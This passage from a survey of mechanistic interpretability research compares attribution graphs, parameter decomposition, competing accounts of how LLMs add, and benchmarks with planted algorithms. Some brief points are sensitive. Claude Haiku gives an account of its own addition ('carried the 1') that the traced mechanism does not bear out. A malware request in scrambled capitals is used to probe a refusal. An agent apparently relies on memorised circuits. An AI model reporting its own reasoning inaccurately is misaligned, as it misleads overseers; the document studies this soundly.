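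The team first tried probes and swaps without looking at an attribution graph, partly to find out whether features were useful. They made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained their probes on quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of current position and line width. The graph corrected this small framing error by showing separate features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line. Together these contributed to features for the number of characters remaining, which combined with features for the next word to predict a newline.

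The features suggested that Haiku sorts positions into overlapping ranges. On the word "called", one active feature covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. Ten such features covered the full span of positions, with wider ranges at higher counts.

Gurnee and colleagues found a different picture when they averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features mark points along this curve, and a mixture of the two or three active ones approximates the stretch between them. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so someone relying on the probe alone might have concluded that the counts lie on a straight line.

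The comparison between position and width is much easier to describe with curves than with separate features, which require listing how each position feature interacts with each width feature. An attention head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain offset, and the match is strongest when the difference between the two counts falls within a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

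To test this account, the team replaced the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but say that splitting a curve into separate features imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation. They still needed the features to find the relevant quantities. They could draw the curve only because they knew how to count the characters at every token, and nobody has a comparable measurement for most of what a language model represents.

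The curves are not universal either. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examines four related tasks in three open models. Similar curves appeared when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. When the model had to combine information from several places or infer the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

### Taking the weights apart

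Attribution graphs start from activations, so each one describes a single prompt, whereas parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in early 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method writes a network's weights as a sum of components and trains these so that each is simple and only a few matter for any given input. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. Later in 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* extended the approach to slightly larger networks. Parameter decomposition doesn't assume that the right units are directions in the activations, but it does assume that the network's computation divides into simple parts, few of which are active at a time.

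OpenAI tried making the model itself easier to read. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One circuit determines whether to close a piece of quoted text in a Python program with a single or a double quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another registers which kind they are. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the text.

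That is an algorithm someone can read from the weights, much as Nanda did for modular addition. But sparser models were less capable, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The models they explained were also trained to be readable and may not use the same methods as ordinary ones, and their attempts to connect sparse models to existing dense models were preliminary.

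### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs can be applied to much larger models, but they often fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the published findings capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of what is missing is in the error terms, which contribute to other nodes but cannot be traced back further or interpreted. In one of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues show for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features. *CLT-Forge (2026)*, which describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 80% for two small open models. The share can fall sharply on unusual text. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters,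 almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find out what had led Haiku to refuse.

A graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct option, 1945. It doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

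A replacement model can also get the right answer in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the two models respond to the same change in activations. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the differences grew over further layers.

Interventions on the original model offer some protection, but the way researchers run them weakens the test. In most cases, Ameisen and colleagues tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their method also holds activations fixed up to the chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on features will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, and chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

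### How dictionaries and labels set the terms

A set of learned features, often called a dictionary, determines what an explanation can include. If the features divide the model's computation in the wrong places, every graph built from them will contain the same mistake.

A transcoder's size affects how narrow its features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but there was none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger transcoders were active on fewer. Someone reading a single graph might label one of these features "say during", although it stands for something narrower.

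The transcoder's design also affects what the graph shows. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another across layers. If the original model has that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

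Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how many learned features correspond to anything in the model. They compared what each feature in 13 open transcoders reads and writes with what the model's own neurons read and write. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for roughly half of all feature activity, and considerably more in some models. The other features varied much more between training runs. In their largest comparison, only about 22,000 of a million features had a close match when they retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

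This partly undercuts the reason for training transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons made a worse replacement model than learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result, but once they trained a simple linear correction, a small set of strongly active neurons predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* proposes tracing circuits directly through neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski report that in some settings these circuits are as small and faithful as those made from features.

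Transcoders still reconstructed the activations more accurately than neurons did, and were much better at isolating specific two-word phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder feature for each of 1,500 phrases, the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase 75.6% of the time. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. An explanation built from neurons could miss a concept that a transcoder would find.

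Labelling features also requires interpretation. People usually label a feature by reading the text on which it is active, but this can confuse what the feature represents with what tends to come next. Ameisen and colleagues mistakenly labelled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The label fitted the examples because a 5 often followed. But it would have placed the result of the calculation at a step where the model was still combining the inputs.

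Labelling by hand is also slow, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to do it instead. However, automatic labels can fail in the same way. When T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break study on open models, automatic labels often missed the features' role in counting. Researchers could recognise these mistakes by comparing each feature with a known number of characters. Ameisen and colleagues could similarly check features for addition by trying all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They expect mislabelling to be worse for features that seem to represent different shades of refusal, where there is no complete list of inputs to try.

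## What have different practices found about addition in language models?

Addition is good for comparing the practices because several teams have studied it in pretrained language models, each starting from a different assumption about what to look for. The right answers are also known, and an experimenter can try every pair of numbers in a range.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's attribution graphs assume that a transcoder's features are the right units. The main example is 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets right. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku works on two aspects of the sum in parallel:

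- **Size.** A feature for "add something near 57" contributes to one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which contributes to one for "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** A feature for numbers ending in 9 contributes to one for "add something ending in 9". This contributes to one for "add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9", which contributes to "the sum ends in 5".

Neither path is enough alone. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer, so the first path can be fairly inaccurate. Haiku also doesn't need to carry a one, because the first path estimates the whole sum.

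The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A model needs an intermediate step like this because a single unit that adds separate contributions from the two numbers, and responds when the total is above a threshold, can't detect only sums equal to 5. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, because those two sums use the same four contributions.

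Anthropic's researchers tested the split by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but the features' labels don't predict every result.

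The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku correctly predicted that the volume was published in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. A researcher who only used prompts such as "36 + 59 =" would not have found this wider role.

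### Numbers as waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for the waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks. They hypothesized that this result from modular addition would carry over to ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. They used GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and first trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

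They then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the logit of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the logits of numbers close to 108, while one raised those of all even numbers. A Fourier transform of these logits showed strong short waves that repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers, along with long waves. Long waves can indicate roughly how large the answer is, and short ones its last digit or whether it is even.

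To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the MLP layers, the attention layers or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.89% | 99.12% | 5.94% |
| Short | 98.10% | 78.36% | 27.08% |

The wrong answers fit the proposed roles. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

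The waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on sums alone, it developed no waves and reached only 94.44% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, trained the same way, reached 53.95%, but it reached 100% when it started with number embeddings from the pretrained model.

But finding waves in embeddings is weak evidence that a model uses them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe predicted the last digit from them no better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is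 chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues therefore call it unreliable to infer from the peaks alone that a model has learned remainders, and they cite Nanda's study and Zhou's as examples of this inference. The criticism doesn't apply to the filtering experiments, which measured the effect on the model's answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, assumed a more specific shape. They proposed that a model represents a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, plus the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, these quantities would trace a helix, a curve that winds around a circle as it advances. They tested three models on all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

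To test the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced GPT-J's activations for the new number with the helix's approximation of those for the original. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activations for the original number. Nine directions chosen by principal component analysis raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no comparable effect, so the result isn't just due to having a flexible formula.

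The choice of periods was less well supported. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 partly because people count in tens. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. They treat the Fourier analysis as preliminary and rely on the interventions.

In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds by a version of the Clock algorithm, which rotates around a circle by one number and then by the other. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 rotates by six tenths of a turn and then nine tenths, ending at the position for 5. The circle with period 100 rotates by 0.36 of a turn and then 0.59, ending at the position for 95. Attention heads bring together the helices that represent the two numbers, MLP layers 14 to 18 convert them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer. The researchers could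 not isolate the multiplication of waves that Clock requires. The helix for the sum also fitted less well in Llama, and they suspect that Llama uses other methods as well.

### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analyzed individual neurons. Their models included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the three in the helix study, and Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They swapped activations between prompts to find the neurons that most affected the models' answers. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce the right answers.

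Nikankin and colleagues drew a grid for each neuron, showing its activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron was most active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and its output weights raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it would slightly raise the score of the answer 158. After inspecting many grids, they defined several types of rule, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

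To test this, they removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it did on other prompts. Removing neurons for several applicable rules at once lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

These results show that the neurons matter for roughly the prompts their labels imply, but not that the labels are the best description. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose types of rule that people can recognise. The account is also poor at predicting mistakes. The researchers had expected the 8-billion-parameter Llama to fail when too few rules applied, but on average more rule neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong than to those it got right. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower on the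 failures.

### One sum under four descriptions

The table shows what a researcher would expect for 36 + 59 under each account. Only the last expectation comes from an experiment on this sum.

| Units | Inside the model | Expected effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | Long waves peak near 95, and short waves favour odd numbers and numbers ending in 5 | Without short waves, an answer such as 93 or 97; without long waves, one such as 85 or 45 |
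| Helix | Positions for 36 and 59 on a line and four circles, then a position for their sum | Replacing the helix for 59 with the one for 58 gives 94 |
| Neurons | Many rules, such as "the second number ends in 9" and "the sum is between 90 and 100" | Removing one rule weakens the answer; removing many makes it wrong |
| Features | An estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 | Changing a last-digit feature changes the last digit and keeps the tens |

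All four accounts combine rough information about size with exact information about remainders. The models' mistakes fit this. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's, so even their wrong answers usually end in the right digit.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from describing addition at different levels. A feature for "the sum ends in 5", a neuron that responds to such sums, and a wave with period 10 that peaks at 5 could all be descriptions of the same activity. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the helix and the two paths as alternative explanations.

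The commenter on Othello-GPT who questioned the contrast between rules and algorithms would ask whether a short description generates all the rules a model uses for addition. The helix might be such a description. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas made of waves and a linear term, they kept about 75% of the performance those neurons gave. The loss could be due to rules that the formulas don't cover, or just to a poor fit.

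The accounts conflict over where a model works out the last digit. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to attention, while the helix and neuron studies attribute most of the calculation to MLP layers. But a filter only shows that information passes through a layer, which may not have calculated it. In GPT-J, some late attention heads take a sum that the MLP layers have already produced and send it to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, removing their short waves would spoil the last digit even if the MLP layers had worked it out.

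Researchers also disagree about how much the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition, call them only part of a more complex mechanism. They found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results suggest a similar limit, since the helix did worse than principal components when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve *x* − *a* = 0. Even for addition, Anthropic's researchers found features for numbers that start with particular digits, which these waves don't describe well.

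### Fourteen months into the year

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these approaches to study Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models arrange the months in a circle, and small networks do modular addition on circles, so it was natural to expect Llama to rotate around a circle of 12.

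Llama instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Using DAS, Feucht and colleagues found that around layer 18, Llama combines the month with the number of months to add. They copied that part of the model's state from calendar questions into ordinary sums. Llama then gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Totals of 9 and 21 produced different answers, although both correspond to September. If Llama had been adding modulo 12, the two states should have been the same. Even for month questions that Llama got wrong, copying the state produced the correct total 63% of the time, which suggests that Llama often fails at the conversion.

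The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the part of the state DAS had identified. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. Removing these 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons follows a wave with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Feucht and colleagues tested every period from 2 to 150, so this step did not assume decimal periods. One neuron may respond to a narrow set of sums, as in the rule-based account, but neurons with the same period together indicate the sum's position on a circle. For these neurons at least, the rules and the circles therefore describe the same mechanism. Removing the two neurons with period 2 made Llama more likely to give a neighbouring number that was odd when the answer was even, or the reverse.

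The study partly identifies the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two weighted sums. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one sum mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the amount to add. But on ordinary addition, both sums mixed both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the operation is harder to see.

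Feucht and colleagues also steered Llama's answers about months using wave probes trained on ordinary addition, but they had to make the waves ten times stronger than usual. They take this to mean that the waves alone may not override the rest of the model. Their evidence comes from a single model, and they did not investigate how it converts 14 to February.

Newer work has not settled on one account of addition. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for mostly treating the model's internal states as discrete variables. It instead describes addition as a noisy rounding of a continuous quantity related to carrying. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that researchers still lack a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models.

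### The carried one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding because training rewards correct predictions.

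Haiku's account was partly right, because the model does have something like a memorised table for last digits. But the graph contained no step for carrying the one. Graphs can miss parts of a computation, so this alone doesn't prove that Haiku never carries.

Studies of other models support the same conclusion. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) expressed the textbook method as a high-level causal model and used interchange interventions to look for a variable representing the carried one. They acknowledge that the language models they tested may have no such variable. Sutter and colleagues later used a more flexible map and found one in Llama, but it was the parasitic feature described earlier.

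Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J's addition mistakes came from forgetting to carry. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry would make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other mistakes.

A researcher who asked Haiku for a candidate algorithm would therefore have got one that solves every sum but relies on a variable these models may not use. A person would probably have suggested the same algorithm.

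Transformers can learn to carry, however. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small models trained from scratch on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, many of which got more than 99.999% of problems right. The researchers started from the models' errors rather than from an algorithm. Early models failed on long chains of carries, so the researchers added more of these to the training data. They then found that the improved models calculate carries explicitly, working from left to right.

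*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication problems whose answers had a space before each digit. It says large pretrained models differ because their training data never required them to carry systematically. How a model splits numbers into tokens may also matter. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, and they caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

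## What do networks with a known algorithm show about each practice?

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-J or Llama adds, so researchers can only judge an explanation by how well it fits and whether interventions support it. The teams that studied permutation networks had both kinds of evidence and still published three different algorithms. If they had known the network's algorithm in advance, they could have checked each explanation against it.

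A published explanation is a poor substitute for a known algorithm. Developers often test automatic methods by checking whether the methods recover a circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small, for sentences like the one in which Kristi gives away a mango. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, swapped activations in each part of the model on 10,000 such sentences. Some parts outside the circuit affected the answer more than some parts inside it. Swapping the activations of one MLP layer outside the circuit changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet a method would score lower for including that layer.

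### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables are built in, the tokens and their position numbers. A programmer can make new ones in two ways:

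- **Elementwise operations** calculate a new value at each position from the values already there. Multiplying the position numbers 0, 1, 2 by 3, for example, gives 0, 3, 6. In a transformer, this is a job for an MLP layer.
- **Select and aggregate** move information between positions. "Select" chooses which positions each position will read from, and "aggregate" averages a variable over them. In a transformer, this is a job for an attention head.

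Lindner and colleagues' main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It needs only three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions.

The table shows the result for the input "x a c x".

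| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To turn the program into a network, Tracr does the following:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It converts each elementwise operation into MLP neurons and each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head.
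4. It assigns these pieces to layers, so that each one comes after everything it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The residual stream of the finished network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. An MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into `is_x` at each x. An attention head then gives equal weight to every position up to the current one and almost no weight to the rest. At "c", it averages the `is_x` values 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers.

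Anyone who prints these 14 values at each layer can more or less read the program from them. That makes compiled networks too easy a test of bottom-up inspection. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

The researchers tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by using gradient descent to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that computes fractions still worked with six dimensions. But compression slightly changed the method used in a network that sorts numbers. The compiled version had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine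 similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. If a researcher's correct description of the new encoding were checked against the original program, it would be marked wrong.

Writing RASP programs is also slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 of them in *TracrBench*, 49 written correctly by GPT-4 and the rest written by hand. They argue that a method that can explain trained transformers should also be able to explain compiled ones, but not the reverse, so compiled networks are suitable for testing a method but not for developing one. Lindner and colleagues are less sure that a method that works on trained transformers would also work on compiled ones, since it might rely on something that only trained networks have.

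### Training a network to follow a circuit

Another way to plant an algorithm is to train a network until it passes interchange interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced this method as interchange intervention training. They illustrate it with a network that computes AND. The planted algorithm says that neuron 1 should hold *a* and neuron 2 should hold *b*, but the network starts with

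- neuron 1 = 0.45*a* + 0.05*b*
- neuron 2 = 0.05*a* + 0.5*b*
- answer = 1 if neuron 1 + neuron 2 is more than 1

It gets all four inputs right. Suppose we run it on the base (0, 1) but take neuron 1's value from the source (1, 0). According to the planted algorithm, *a* and *b* are now both 1, so the answer should be 1. But the neurons' values are 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, and the network outputs 0. Six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

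Training adjusts the weights to bring the swapped network's output closer to the planted algorithm's answer. In this example, a single adjustment raised the accuracy to 100%. Geiger and colleagues proved that when the training loss reaches zero, the planted algorithm passes every swap.

However, this method only swaps parts that correspond to something in the algorithm. The other parts are free to do calculations of their own, and Gupta and colleagues found that they often did. Their stricter version reduces three gaps during training. In the notation used earlier, with *y* for the right answer on base *b*, they are:

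- N(*b*) against *y*, so that the network does the task
- N(*b*; L ← *s*) against A(*b*; V ← *s*), so that each part L of the circuit plays the role of its variable V
- N(*b*; U ← *s*) against *y*, so that swapping a part U outside the circuit changes nothing

Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified version of the two-name circuit from GPT-2 small. The weights of these transformers look much more like those of ordinary networks than the weights of compiled networks do. For the fraction program, they measured how much each network's spread of weights differed from that of a normally trained network, with 0 meaning identical. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the InterpBench network 0.16.

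### Which search methods found the circuits

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the networks. These methods search for the connections that matter to a network's answer. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection if intervening on it makes little difference. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refined version smooths these estimates using "integrated gradients". Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts the network can do without, and another version does the same for connections.

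Each method's score measures how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the others. ACDC scored higher overall. The table's middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
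| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

The top three methods perform similarly. ACDC's lead over connection-based probing is statistically significant but very small, and its lead over integrated gradients could be chance. The gap between ACDC and part-based probing is more informative because earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits found by hand, had not distinguished the two.

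But the way these networks were trained may have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap in their validation data succeeded. Small gradients would handicap plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which depend on them, but not ACDC, which intervenes directly. The refined version of attribution patching still did well, so small gradients can't handicap every gradient method.

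### A test that the network has already passed

The circularity is worse for interchange interventions. Gupta and colleagues stopped training their 16 main networks only when the planted circuit passed these interventions. If a researcher then proposes the planted algorithm and it scores 100%, that shows the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that interchange interventions would pick out the right algorithm in a network not trained to pass them.

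Other interventions gave less clear results. Swapping a single part outside the circuit, or replacing it with its average, almost never changed the answer, but replacing it with zeros sometimes did. In a network that compares how many opening and closing tokens have appeared so far, half of the parts outside the circuit changed the answer at least 75% of the time when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the planted circuits are "not entirely true", but they note that many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable. Replacing all the outside parts with their averages at once left the 14 classification networks with accuracies between 63% and 100%.

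The planted answer is also coarse, because training fixes the roles of whole attention heads and MLP layers but not how they carry them out. InterpBench therefore provides no correct answer to questions like how neurons combine waves in modular addition.

A bigger limitation is that circuit-discovery methods return only a list of connections. A method could get a perfect score on the fraction network without showing researchers that the network calculates fractions. Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models, has a separate track for locating causal variables, but a researcher still has to specify which variable to look for. Neither kind of test would expose a framing error, because the benchmark's designers have already chosen the terms for describing the algorithm.

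### Asking AI agents what each part does

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether an AI agent can explain a circuit, rather than locate it. They took 84 InterpBench networks and used the original RASP programs to describe what each of their 163 circuit components does. The agent gets the circuit's location and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at activations, writes a hypothesis, and designs and runs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another.

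At the end, the agent chooses one of five labels for each component. In the fraction network, for example, the MLP layer is an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". Khan and colleagues reveal the labels only after the agent has settled on its hypotheses, so that the labels don't restrict what it can propose. The agent also describes each component in words and says what the whole network does. Two language models grade these descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

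| Model running the agent | Label | Description of component | Description of task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common label would score 0.44. The task scores are also hard to interpret, because an agent might guess the task from the examples without looking inside the network. The component descriptions are the best measure, and even the strongest agents scored only about 0.6 on them.

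The stronger models usually started with hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. They failed more often later, when they planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or never reached a verdict. So on these networks, testing a hypothesis was harder than thinking of one. That may not be true of networks that use unfamiliar methods, such as adding numbers by rotating around a circle. The planted programs count, sort and match, which anyone who has learned to program already knows how to describe, so the agents didn't have to come up with an unfamiliar method.

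Planted networks do have the advantage that an agent can't have read about them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six tasks with published circuits. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But the same model did about as well when it explained a fixed set of results in one go, without designing any experiments. It also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits, and could guess others from superficial clues.

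Sometimes the agent disagreed with the published explanation and was probably right. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in a small language model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### A hidden rule for labelling digits

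In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a challenge that did test whether researchers could find the right terms for themselves. He suspected they had been choosing problems that suited their methods. So he made up two labelling rules, trained a network on each, and published the networks without the rules. He describes the outcome in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

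One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1. Casper said the rule was simple and gave one picture of a "1" as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, began with the activations of the network's last 200 neurons. They plotted these along the two directions of greatest variation, and the images formed a V, with class 0 near the corner and class 1 along the two arms.

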